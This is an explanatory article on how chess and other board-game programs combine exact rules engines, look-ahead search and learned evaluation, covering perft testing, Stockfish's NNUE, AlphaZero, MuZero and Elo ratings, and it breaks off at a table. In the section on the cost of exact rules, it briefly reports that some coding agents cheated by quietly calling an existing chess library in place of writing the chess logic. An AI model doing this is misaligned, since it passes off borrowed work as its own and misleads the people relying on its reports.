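# Exact game rules with look-ahead search versus learned models in board-game AI

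## The three parts of a game-playing program: rules, search and evaluation

Most strong programs for board games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) have three parts. A rules engine lists the legal moves in a position, works out the exact position after a move and recognises the end of the game. A look-ahead search examines possible continuations move by move before the program chooses a move. An evaluation function scores a position without looking any further ahead.

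Programmers can write the rules, search and evaluation by hand or train a neural network to do each job, and researchers have tried most of the combinations. The strongest chess engines use hand-written code for the rules and search and learn only the evaluation. Other systems learn the rules too, or drop the search, and some of them play extremely well. Exact rules plus search is therefore the stronger approach only under certain conditions.

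### One chess move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the Bell Laboratories mathematician Claude Shannon described how the three parts work together. One of his examples, an exchange of queens, needs all of them. Suppose White can capture Black's queen with its own. The rules engine finds this capture among the legal moves, of which a typical position has about 30, and produces the resulting position. The evaluation function then scores it. Shannon's illustrative function counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. White was level before the capture and is now about 9 points ahead, so the program has to search a move further to see Black recapture.

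That score is badly wrong if Black can recapture, and the search is what corrects it. The program asks the rules engine for Black's replies, scores the position after each one, and assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. One of those replies takes the white queen, so the capture is worth about 0. In symbols, if P is the present position, M_i one of White's moves and M_ij one of Black's replies to it, White plays the M_i that makes

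min over j of f(M_ij M_i P)

as large as possible. In Shannon's small worked case White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The same procedure extends to any depth, with maximising and minimising in alternation.

In principle, search and evaluation can substitute for each other. Nim, a game where players take matches from piles, has an exact evaluation. When the pile sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing if every column holds an even number of ones. A player who uses this formula needs to look only one move ahead. Conversely, a search that reached the end of every line would need no evaluation. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 such lines, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to get through them. Real programs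 fall between these extremes. Even at the extremes, a player needs the rules to determine which moves exist and where they lead.

### Definitions

A position includes everything that determines how a game can continue, not only where the pieces stand. For chess, Shannon also lists the side to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which determines whether a pawn may capture *en passant*) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty such moves allow a draw. For simplicity, Shannon left out the rule that a third repetition of a position is a draw.

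Chess programs that don't track earlier positions have lost half-points to draws by repetition. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network trained on a standard notation that records castling rights and the fifty-move count but no earlier positions, so the network could not detect repetitions. The team added code that overrides the network and scores a move as a draw if it would trigger the repetition rule. The program still cannot plan ahead to avoid a repetition that an opponent is steering towards.

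A legal move is a move that the rules permit in the current position. The transition function takes a position and a legal move and returns the next position. In chess, each move leads to exactly one position, but in backgammon the next position also depends on the dice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a general form that covers both cases, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, "model" means this function together with the rule that assigns rewards. Rawat calls a model "a simulator you can call". A rules engine is an exact model in that sense. A learned model is a neural network trained to predict what follows from a move, and it takes the place of the rules engine.

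A terminal position is one in which the game is over, for instance by checkmate. The rules fix its value, usually −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. For other positions, a program normally has only an estimate of the value.

Chess, shogi and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. Card games are not, and neither is Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Because chess has perfect information and no element of chance, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play. Shannon called this an existence theorem, since it guarantees that each position has a correct evaluation but gives no practical way to find it.

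Self-play is training on games that a program plays against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used it to train DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random moves and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. AlphaZero's neural network outputs the probability that each move is good and the expected result of the game. Many systems use two networks instead, a policy network for the moves and a value network for the result. AlphaZero's training adjusts the expected result towards the actual result of each game, and the move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.

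### Which parts are code and which are learned

Shannon's division into search and evaluation lasted for decades. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces it from Alan Turing's work in the early 1950s to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while examining some 200 million positions a second. During this period Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved its evaluation with practice, but learned evaluations did not overtake hand-written ones at the top level until the 2010s. The turning point came in Go, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, AlphaGo learned from millions of moves in amateur games, its successor AlphaZero received only the rules, and MuZero learned without being given the rules.

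| System | Rules | Look-ahead search | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Exact, on purpose-built chips | Alpha-beta search, hand-built | Hand-written, with over 8,000 features |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Code | Alpha-beta search, code | Learned |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Code | Monte Carlo tree search, code | Learned |
| MuZero (2019) | Learned model inside the search; code lists the legal moves in the position on the board | Monte Carlo tree search, code | Learned |
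| Chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues (2024) | Code lists the legal moves | None | Learned |
| General chatbot playing unaided | No code; only what the network absorbed from text | None in code | Absorbed from text |

Alpha-beta search finds the best move, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply, and skips branches that cannot change the answer. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree one position at a time, visits promising moves more often and averages the values it finds.

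Stockfish, a free chess engine maintained by volunteers, evaluated positions using only a hand-written sum of features until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. They removed the hand-written part entirely in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. Evaluation is the one part of the three where learning has clearly proved better at the top of computer chess.

The table's "code" entries also cover varied uses of the rules. AlphaZero's rules engine simulates moves inside the search, detects the end of the game and scores terminal positions. It also removes illegal moves from the network's output and adds castling rights and a repetition count to its input, so even the learned part receives a fair amount of exact knowledge. MuZero, described in Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did without most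 of this. Its search runs entirely inside a learned model, and code filters out illegal moves only at the position where the search starts.

The "searchless" chess programs built on transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, still use code for the rules. In the main version by Ruoss and colleagues, code lists the legal moves, the network predicts the chance of winning from the position and each move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. In a variant, the network scores positions instead of moves, so the code has to make every legal move first, which amounts to a search one move deep. BT4 is a newer transformer from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, choosing moves from its policy network alone, won all five games against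 a human rated above 2100. Five games is a tiny sample, although the paper also rates BT4's policy at grandmaster level.

### Elo ratings and their limits

Ratings like that 2100 come from a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only differences on it mean anything. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected score of the higher-rated player is

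E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take the gain that Stockfish's developers report for version 19 over version 18, up to 44 points. Then 10^(−44/400) is about 0.776 and E is 1/1.776, or 0.563. The new version should score about 56 points in 100 games against the old one. The formula leaves open how it gets them: 13 wins and 87 draws would do it, and so would 56 wins and 44 losses. Among top engines, which draw a great deal, the real pattern is much nearer the former. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

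(Readers who check the AlphaZero paper will find the formula there with the exponential function *e* in place of 10. Taken literally, this would make a 400-point lead worth only 73%. It is probably a slip, since the rating program that the team used works on the usual scale.)

Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable. In 2024, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the chess site Lichess. Against other programs on the same site, it reached 2299. If two players in one pool were 596 points apart, the stronger would be expected to score 97% against the weaker, but here both ratings belong to the same network. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Humans resign lost games, while programs play on. Few humans on the site ever play programs, so the two sets of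 ratings may have drifted apart. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Neither rating can be singled out as the network's strength, so comparing only the 2895 with an engine's rating from another list is not meaningful.

Subtracting a constant does not convert one rating scale to another. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list for engines, runs some of its programs on Lichess to see how the two scales relate. In May 2026 the index rated one Stockfish 18 bot higher than Lichess blitz did (3582 against 2981) and a much weaker Stockfish 18 bot lower (1427 against 1685). Two bots running the engine Reckless are 214 points apart on the index and 150 apart on Lichess, which under the Elo formula would mean expected scores of 77% and 70% for the same pairing. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* states that ratings only compare players within one pool.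 It adds that the site uses Glicko-2, a later system than Elo, so the term "Lichess Elo" in many papers is imprecise.

A difference between two systems is meaningful when they played in the same pool under the same conditions and the time per move is stated.

### What "exact rules plus search wins" can mean

The claim that exact rules help might mean that, at equal thinking time, a program with exact rules and search scores more points. Testing this requires changing one part of the program and keeping the others fixed, which the field's most famous match did not do. In December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish 8 at a minute a move. Both programs searched with exact rules, but they differed in type of search, evaluation and hardware, so the result doesn't show whether exact rules help. It is also out of date as a ranking, because Stockfish's developers rated version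 11, released in 2020, 150 Elo above the version that lost, and they adopted a learned evaluation after that. Comparing MuZero with AlphaZero does isolate the rules, because MuZero searches with a learned model instead. In 2019, with the same number of search steps per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so in at least one careful experiment exact rules gave no advantage in strength.

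Or the claim might be about computation, where the evidence more firmly favours hand-coded rules. Shannon called the design of a machine that merely plays legal chess "trivial", and such a machine needs no training. Learning, by contrast, can take a great deal of computation. AlphaZero's team used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate its self-play games, and Ruoss and colleagues needed the equivalent of 8,864 days of unparallelised Stockfish computing time to label their training data. Most of that computation went into learning judgement rather than rules, so it shows what learning requires in general. The computation per move is a better guide. Whether a learned model is practical depends on the search that uses it. AlphaZero already ran a large network on each new position, so MuZero's learned model kept the computation per search step at the same order of magnitude. In 2017,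 though, AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so replacing Stockfish's move-making code with a comparable network would almost certainly make it far slower.

A correct rules engine is guaranteed never to play an illegal move or miss a checkmate on the board, but a neural network is not, however strong it is. A system's illegal-move rate, the share of its proposed moves that the rules forbid, does not always fall as its playing strength rises. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, at 1755 against programs on Lichess, which is respectable for a system with no chess code. They left out the more capable GPT-4 because a 2023 test had found that it struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, but such ratings are still hard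 to interpret, because a test that allows a second try after an illegal move will give the same chatbot a different rating from a test that counts the move as a loss.

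## What exact rules give a look-ahead search

During a search, the rules engine makes a move, undoes it when the search has finished with it, and makes the next one, millions of times a second. The search does not check whether the rules engine is correct.

### Inside a chess rules engine

The program first needs a way to store the board. Some programs use an array of 64 squares. Most fast ones use bitboards, which are 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square. They keep a separate bitboard for each kind of piece of each color, such as white knights or black pawns, so the processor can shift or compare a whole set of pieces in one instruction.

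Chess programs usually generate moves in two stages, which *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) lists as part of the standard design. The program first finds pseudo-legal moves, which follow each piece's movement rules but ignore the king's safety, and then removes those that leave the king in check. For knights, it computes the possible destinations from each of the 64 squares at start-up and looks them up afterwards. Rooks, bishops and queens are harder because the first piece in their path stops them. The engine FUSC#, described in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), also computes their moves in advance, for every arrangement of pieces on the line. A row has eight squares, each empty or occupied, which makes 256 arrangements, so a table of rook moves along the rows needs 64 × 256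 = 16,384 entries. Columns and diagonals take an extra step because their squares are not next to each other in the 64-bit number.

The filter enforces a single article of the Laws of Chess, which are published by FIDE, the international chess federation. The version in force since January 2023 forbids any move that exposes the mover's own king to attack or leaves it under attack (FIDE, 2022). So a player in check must move the king, capture the attacker or block its line. A pinned piece, one that shields its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen, can move only along the line of the pin. Programmers can easily miss that a pinned piece still gives check, so the enemy king may not step onto a square it attacks, even if the piece could not legally move there.

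The simplest way to filter out illegal moves is to make each move, test whether an enemy piece attacks the king, and take the move back. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* article, a program that does this makes and unmakes every move twice, once to test it and once to search it. Other generators find the checks and pins first and produce only legal moves. Stockfish delays the test until the search reaches a move, so it avoids testing the remaining moves when the search abandons the position early.

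Taking a move back requires information that the new position no longer contains. After a rook captures a piece, the board does not show whether that piece was a knight or a bishop, or whether the rook still had the right to castle before the move. The program therefore saves such facts before each move and restores them when it takes the move back.

Castling, a joint move of the king and rook, depends on the game's history as well as the current position. A player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses it on one side once that side's rook has moved. Castling is temporarily illegal if a piece stands between the king and rook, or if the enemy attacks any square the king starts on, crosses or lands on. The rook may cross an attacked square, which can happen when castling queenside.

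En passant is rare but easy for a move generator to get wrong. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move. The capture removes two pawns from the same row at once. If only those two pawns stood between the capturing side's king and an enemy rook on that row, the capture exposes the king and is illegal, although neither pawn was pinned on its own. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft Results* includes this case in one of its test positions. White has 14 moves there, and Black has 191 replies in total, none of them en passant. Two of White's moves are double pawn advances that appear to allow an en passant capture, but either capture would expose Black's king to a rook. A generator that checks only for ordinary pins would count 193 replies.

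Mate is easy to detect once the list of legal moves is right. If the list is empty, the position is checkmate when an enemy piece attacks the king and stalemate, a draw, when none does. Repetition is harder to detect. Under FIDE's definition, two positions are the same only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares and both players have the same possible moves. Two boards that look identical can therefore count as different, because an en passant capture was available the first time or because a king has since lost the right to castle. A player may claim a draw at the third occurrence, and the fifth ends the game without a claim. A player may also claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and after seventy-five the game ends automatically unless the last move gave mate. A program therefore needs a counter for these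 moves and a record of earlier positions. Axon, the chess program in *A New Approach to Draw Detection by Move Repetition in Computer Chess* (2004), gives its repetition test the whole list of moves from the start of the search.

A chess game is drawn when neither player could give checkmate by any series of legal moves. This rule is hard to code exactly, because a locked wall of pawns can cause such a draw even with many pieces left on the board. Programs generally recognise the simple cases, such as king against king, and leave the rest to the fifty-move rule.

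### Counting moves to test the code

Programmers test a chess program's rules with perft, short for "performance test", which counts every legal sequence of moves of a given length from a given position. They then compare the total with a published one. Length is measured in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn. At the start of a game, White has 20 moves (16 with pawns and 4 with knights) and Black has 20 replies to each, so the first two totals are 20 and 400. The next three are 8,902, 197,281 and 4,865,609. In 2017, Ankan Banerjee computed the total for fifteen half-moves, which is about 2 × 10^21.

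If a total is wrong, the programmer splits it by first move and compares each part with a trusted program's figures. The programmer then plays the move whose count differs, counts again to a depth one half-move shorter, and repeats this until a single position with a wrong move list remains.

The starting position is a weak test of the special rules because, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, no en passant capture occurs before the fifth half-move, no castling before the seventh and no promotion before the ninth. Programmers have therefore collected positions where these moves come up early. In one known as Kiwipete, White has 48 moves, two of them castling, and promotions occur by the fourth half-move. Searching only three half-moves from another position exposed bugs in engines that were several years old.

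Matching totals are strong evidence that a move generator is correct, but it may still fail in positions that the count did not reach. In *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!* (2019), Martin Bryant describes how a rewritten move generator for the program Colossus passed the standard tests, which covered hundreds of billions of positions. He then tried a position with a forced mate in 89 moves, and Colossus reported a mate in 8. Its line ended with White's queen giving check along the bottom row, where Colossus found no legal reply. Black actually had four, because a pawn could block the check by moving onto the bottom row and promoting to a queen, rook, bishop or knight. The faulty routine missed blocks of this kind by black pawns but not by white ones. Counting two half-moves ahead from the position just before the check would have exposed the bug, giving 386 instead of the correct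 390.

Those who replied to Bryant disagreed about the remedy. Uri Blass proposed shallow counts from thousands of positions taken from real games. Martin Sedlak preferred a few dozen artificial positions, arguing that nearly all positions from real games test nothing unusual. Using both sets of positions takes little effort.

Perft also ignores draws by repetition, by the fifty-move rule and by lack of mating material, so a perfect score doesn't show that the code for those rules is correct. Playing games against another engine tests some of it. A more formal approach is to describe the game as a set of starting states and permitted transitions, then use a program called a model checker to search for states that violate a stated condition. Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues (2026), in *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with PROB*, do this with a tool whose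 examples include chess and Connect Four. For chess, one natural condition would be that the player who has just moved is never in check. Nobody can explore all of chess this way. The paper explains the method using a pair of traffic lights with six states.

### Minimax and alpha-beta on one tree

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the positions after A at 5 and 7 and those after B at 3 and 9, where higher is better for the program. Minimax, the procedure in Shannon's queen exchange, assumes that the opponent picks the reply with the lowest score. A is worth min(5, 7) = 5 and B is worth min(3, 9) = 3, so the program plays A.

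Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. It keeps two bounds as it searches the tree: alpha, the score the program can already secure, and beta, the score to which the opponent can already hold the program. After the search finishes with A, alpha is 5. It then starts on B and finds the reply worth 3. B is now worth at most 3, which is less than 5, so the search drops B without examining the reply worth 9.

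The saving depends on the order. If the search had started with B, it would have had a bound of only 3 when it came to A, both replies to A would have beaten that, and it would have examined all four positions. With perfect ordering, a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d half-moves needs

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

evaluations instead of b^d, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For the small tree this is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For 30 moves and eight half-moves it is about 1.6 million instead of 656 billion. Real engines do not order moves perfectly, but they get close enough for alpha-beta search to reach much greater depths than plain minimax.

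Alpha-beta never changes the answer, given the scores at the bottom of the tree, but engines add riskier shortcuts that can. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes null-move pruning, in which the program lets one side move twice in a row. If that side has no advantage even after the extra move, its first move was probably bad and the program can drop it. Skipping a turn is illegal in chess, but the programmer breaks the rule deliberately and knows where in the search it is broken.

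### How one wrong reply changes the move

A legality error that nobody knows about is another matter. The same small tree shows what can happen.

| Rules engine | Replies to A | Replies to B | Computed value of A | Computed value of B | Move played | True value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5, 7 | 3, 9 | 5 | 3 | A | 5 |
| Adds a forbidden reply to A | 5, 7, 2 | 3, 9 | 2 | 3 | B | 3 |
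| Omits a reply to B | 5, 7 | 9 | 5 | 9 | B | 3 |

In the second row, the rules engine lists a reply to A, worth 2, that the rules forbid. A's value drops to 2 and the program plays B, giving up 2 points to avoid an illegal reply. It also has to examine B's reply worth 9, because with alpha at only 2 the reply worth 3 no longer lets it stop searching B. In the third row, the rules engine no longer lists the illegal reply but omits B's reply worth 3, so B appears to be worth 9. The program plays B, and the opponent, who knows the rules, answers with the move worth 3.

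Many errors do no harm. A phantom reply to A worth 8 would leave A's value at 5, and so would a missing 7. An error matters when it affects the best reply, because that is the one minimax selects. If a position has thirty legal replies and one phantom, the phantom sets the value whenever it has the lowest score. Each level of the tree passes only one number upwards, so a single error far down can decide the move at the top. Errors in the program's own moves have the opposite effect, so a phantom makes the position look too good and a missing move makes it look too bad.

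Bryant's false mate came from a missing reply in code that a careful programmer had tested at length. A learned model can make both kinds of error, and its errors tend to grow as the search goes deeper.

### What else depends on exact positions

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For example, White can bring out the two knights in either order, with the same black move in between. *Neural Networks for Chess* recommends reusing the first result instead of searching the same tree again, and engines do this with a transposition table, a large store of positions already searched. For each position, the table keeps the evaluation, the best move and any bounds from the earlier search, according to SPEC's description of *706.stockfish_r*, a processor benchmark built from Stockfish.

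To find an entry, the program computes a key from the position, usually by Zobrist hashing. This method assigns a random 64-bit number to each combination of piece and square, then combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board with exclusive-or. Applying the same number twice cancels it, so updating the key for a knight's new square takes two operations, one to remove the knight from the old square and one to add it to the new one. Further numbers stand for the side to move, the castling rights and a possible en passant capture. Because the order of the operations does not matter, both knight sequences produce the same key.

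Storing results for positions already counted can save much of the time needed to count move sequences. In August 2026, Fors reported in *Mindchess* a speed of 55.7 billion sequences a second on 16 processor cores without such a table. At that speed, counting the 69 trillion sequences of ten half-moves from the starting position would take about 21 minutes. With a table and 32 workers, the count took 9.6 seconds. A playing engine gains less because alpha-beta search already skips many of the repeated positions.

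Transposition-table keys usually leave out the game's history, so even an engine with perfect rules can reuse a score that may be wrong because the position is one repetition away from a draw in the current line. Programmers generally accept the occasional mistake.

Proven mates depend on exact rules more strictly. An evaluation function might give a position a 97% chance of winning, but a king in check with no legal moves is a certain loss, and the search can carry that certainty back up the tree. A mate in two is proven if White has a move after which every black reply allows an immediate mate. The proof is worthless if the program omits even one legal reply, as happened with Colossus, and the program can miss a real mate if it includes an illegal reply.

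An endgame tablebase is a database of the exact result of every position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build it backwards from all the checkmates. They mark the positions from which a player can reach a checkmate, then the positions where every move leads to one of those, and so on until they find no new positions. The remaining positions are draws. For king and queen against king, symmetry leaves about 37,000 arrangements of the pieces. For seven pieces there are about 424 trillion positions, and the most widely used seven-piece tables, finished in 2018, take 18.4 terabytes. As of 2026, the eight-piece tables are incomplete. Some tablebase wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond the depth of any search. When captures bring a line down to seven pieces, an engine with access to the tables can stop searching that line and look up the result.

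A network such as MuZero represents a position as a hidden state, a list of numbers that cannot directly supply a transposition key, a proof of checkmate or a tablebase lookup. If two sequences of knight moves reach the same position, the learned model produces a list for each. The lists may be very close, but MuZero's training does not force them to be equal, as a shared key requires. Treating close lists as the same would sometimes merge two positions that differ by one pawn. MuZero also cannot prove a checkmate, because inside the search it has a predicted value and predicted move probabilities but no list of legal moves, so it cannot establish that a player has none. A tablebase lookup requires the square of every piece, which the hidden state does not contain in readable form. Researchers can train a second network to recover the squares, but if that network puts a king one square off,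 the program looks up a different position.

The reliable remedy is to replay the moves on an exact board alongside the search, which brings back the rules engine that the learned model replaced. This is consistent with MuZero matching AlphaZero in chess. AlphaZero had exact rules but played without tablebases, so the comparison doesn't show how much tablebases would have added.

### The price of exact rules

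Someone has to write the rules as code, but for chess this is a modest job because the Laws are public and stable. Acher and Jézéquel put a typical complete engine at 500 to 5,000 lines. Writing one has also become cheap. Between February and April 2026, they had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, build 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages without giving them any chess knowledge. At a uniform price for the text processed, a first working engine cost roughly $2 to $30 in a common language and roughly $60 to $480 in harder ones, including the typesetting language LaTeX and the deliberately minimal Brainfuck. A few agents cheated; early drafts of one engine, for example, quietly called an existing chess library to handle the chess. These prices are also a poor guide to games whose rules nobody has written down, because chess is about as well documented as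 a game can be.

The rules must also be correct, and chess has published move counts to check them against. Acher and Jézéquel's agents wrote correctness tests without being asked, and the counts gave them an exact target. In *A comparison of some Perft programs* (2026), a forum thread, Banerjee reported that AI agents had more than doubled the speed of an old move-counting program, and admitted to not having gone through all the details of the new code. This would be reckless with most software, but a wrong perft total reveals many errors, though Bryant's experience is a reason not to rely on it completely.

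Finally, the code must run fast. Fors's single-threaded figure is about 3.7 billion sequences a second from the starting position on a desktop processor, and Banerjee's program reaches about 2,110 billion a second from the Kiwipete position on one Nvidia graphics card. These figures overstate what a playing engine can do, because a perft program never evaluates positions and can skip making the last move of each sequence by adding the length of the move list instead. In the forum thread under Albert's *Writing the fastest move generator. Up to 4BNodes/s* (2025), this counting trick made Richard Delorme's program ten times faster. Steve Maughan answered a post by Delorme with figures for one engine on one laptop, which ran at about 160 million sequences a second in perft and about 7 million positions a second in a real search. Aleks Peshkov, another programmer in the thread, objected that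 most of this gap comes from the counting trick, and that the two speeds should differ by less than a factor of two if both counted positions actually visited.

Either way, applying the rules takes up little of an engine's search time. In a 2020 post quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Robert Hyatt, author of the engine Crafty, doubted that any engine spends more than 10% of its search time generating moves. If so, a move generator that is 20% faster speeds up the whole engine by at most about 2%. Hyatt advised worrying only about matching the counts exactly.

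## How a learned evaluation guides the search

If generating moves takes at most a tenth of a chess engine's search time, most of the rest goes to evaluating positions and choosing which ones to search. Two designs have reached the top of computer chess. Stockfish evaluates a huge number of positions with a small neural network. AlphaZero and its open-source follower Leela Chess Zero evaluate far fewer positions with a much larger network, which also guides the choice of positions to search next. Both designs call a hand-written rules engine at every step.

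### Stockfish's small network

Alpha-beta search needs one number for each position at the bottom of its tree. If the search stops in the middle of an exchange, it misses the recapture, as in Shannon's queen example. This is called the horizon effect. Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, describes the standard remedy, in which the engine continues with captures only and calls the evaluation function when no captures are left. The network therefore mostly scores quiet positions, and Lombardo trained only on quiet positions.

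Stockfish uses an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" with its initials reversed. Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, and volunteers ported it to Stockfish in 2020. In that version, each input was a yes-or-no fact such as "this side's king is on e1 and there is a white knight on b1". Multiplying 64 king squares by 10 kinds of piece other than kings and 64 squares for the piece gives the 40,960 inputs per side that Näf describes in *NNUE*. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives 41,024, because the chess version kept one unused slot per king square from the shogi version.

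Each fact has its own list of 256 weights. The program adds up the lists for all the true facts, and the 256 totals, called the accumulator, summarise the board relative to one king. It does the same for the other king. The 512 totals then pass through two layers of 32 units to a single output, the score. Nearly all the network's weights are in the first step, but at most 30 facts per side are true at once, one for each piece on the board other than the kings.

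Suppose White now plays a knight from b1 to c3, with the white king on e1. One fact stops being true and another becomes true. The program updates White's totals *a* with

a_new = a_old − w(king e1, knight b1) + w(king e1, knight c3)

In an invented example, three of the 256 totals are 40, −12 and 7 before a knight moves from b1 to c3. If the weights for the knight on b1 are 5, 3 and −2, and those for the knight on c3 are 9, −4 and 6, the new totals are 40 − 5 + 9 = 44, −12 − 3 − 4 = −19 and 7 + 2 + 6 = 15. The program updates Black's totals the same way with a different pair of lists. This takes 512 additions and subtractions per side, compared with 7,680 for summing all 30 lists again. An answer on Chess Stack Exchange works through the pawn move e2–e4 the same way and counts 2 operations on whole lists instead of 31.

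The shortcut fails when a king moves. Chess for All Ages (2020) explains that every fact includes a king's position, so a king move changes all of that side's facts and the program has to sum the lists again. The other side's totals do not need to be summed again, because the ten kinds of piece do not include kings.

All this depends on exact rules, because the rules engine supplies the list of what changed. An ordinary capture also removes the fact for the captured piece, castling moves a rook as well as the king, and promotion replaces a pawn with another piece. In an en passant capture, the captured pawn is not on the square where the capturing pawn lands. If the code got that wrong, the totals would still include the captured pawn in every later position on that line. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a copy of the Chess Programming Wiki's article, the routines that make and unmake a move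 also perform the update. The weights are whole numbers, so subtracting a list exactly reverses adding it, however many times the search makes and unmakes moves. As with Zobrist keys, two sequences of knight moves that reach the same position also produce the same totals. A learned model that represents the position as a hidden state does not produce a list of moved pieces, so an engine built on one could not use this method.

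Stockfish's developers originally trained the network on Stockfish's own searches. The program played itself, searching to a fixed depth or number of positions, and the training data recorded each position with its search score and the result of the game. The network learned to estimate in a fraction of a microsecond the score that a much longer search had produced. The data now comes largely from Leela, which uses the rival design. Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and for version 19 the developers rescored hundreds of billions of positions with a strong Leela network. Much of Stockfish's evaluation is therefore now an approximation of Leela's that is fast enough for alpha-beta search.

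Version 18 also added inputs for which pieces threaten which others, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats follow from how the pieces move, so the network's inputs now encode more of the rules than they did in 2020.

### AlphaZero's and Leela's large network

In AlphaZero, Monte Carlo tree search uses the neural network's move probabilities to choose which moves to explore, and the network's predictions of the game's result to evaluate the positions those moves lead to.

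A simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At each position s that is already in the tree, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

In this formula, called PUCT, Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total number for all the moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The Q term favours moves that have done well. The other term favours moves that have a high probability from the network but few simulations so far, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move.

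Suppose a position has three moves and 25 simulations so far, and c is 1.5. The exploration term for move A is then 1.5 × 0.6 × √25 / 17, or about 0.265.

| Move | P | Simulations | Q | Exploration term | Total | Total after the next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.265 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.432 |

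The program selects B. The rules engine makes the move, and the program repeats the calculation in the resulting position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. If the game has ended there, the rules give an exact result. Otherwise the network evaluates the position once and supplies probabilities for its legal moves. The program then passes the value back up, changing its sign at each step because the players take turns. Suppose the value is −0.25 when it reaches B. B's average drops from 0.20 to (8 × 0.20 − 0.25)/9 = 0.15, and C becomes the next move to try, although the network gave it a probability of only 0.1. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations, since a high average from one or two tries might be due to luck.

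The formula can keep the program from ever trying a winning move if the network gives that move a low probability. Suppose the best move's total settles at 0.15 and the network gives another move a probability of 0.001. If untried moves start with a Q of 0, as they do in AlphaZero, the program will not try this move until 0.0015 × √N(s) exceeds 0.15, which takes 10,000 simulations through that position. Almost no position a few moves down the tree gets that many.

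Training partly counteracts this. At the root of the tree AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities during self-play, so unlikely moves get some attention. After each game, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the actual result, v the predicted result, p the network's probabilities and π the share of simulations that each move received. Each round of training gives the next search better probabilities to start from.

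Leela's developers have since replaced AlphaZero's convolutional network, a type designed for images, with transformers. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained one with 243 million parameters on 500 million self-play games. They found that most of its attention heads, which determine how much each square influences the others, matched the movement of a particular piece. For instance, one head linked squares a knight's move apart. So the network had learned much about how pieces move, even though the search already has code for that.

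### Speed and championship results

That transformer performs about 12.8 billion arithmetic operations per evaluation. The layers after the accumulator in Stockfish's 2020 network need fewer than 20,000 multiplications. This gap explains most of the difference in search speed.

| Program | Positions per second | Hardware and date |
|---|---|---|
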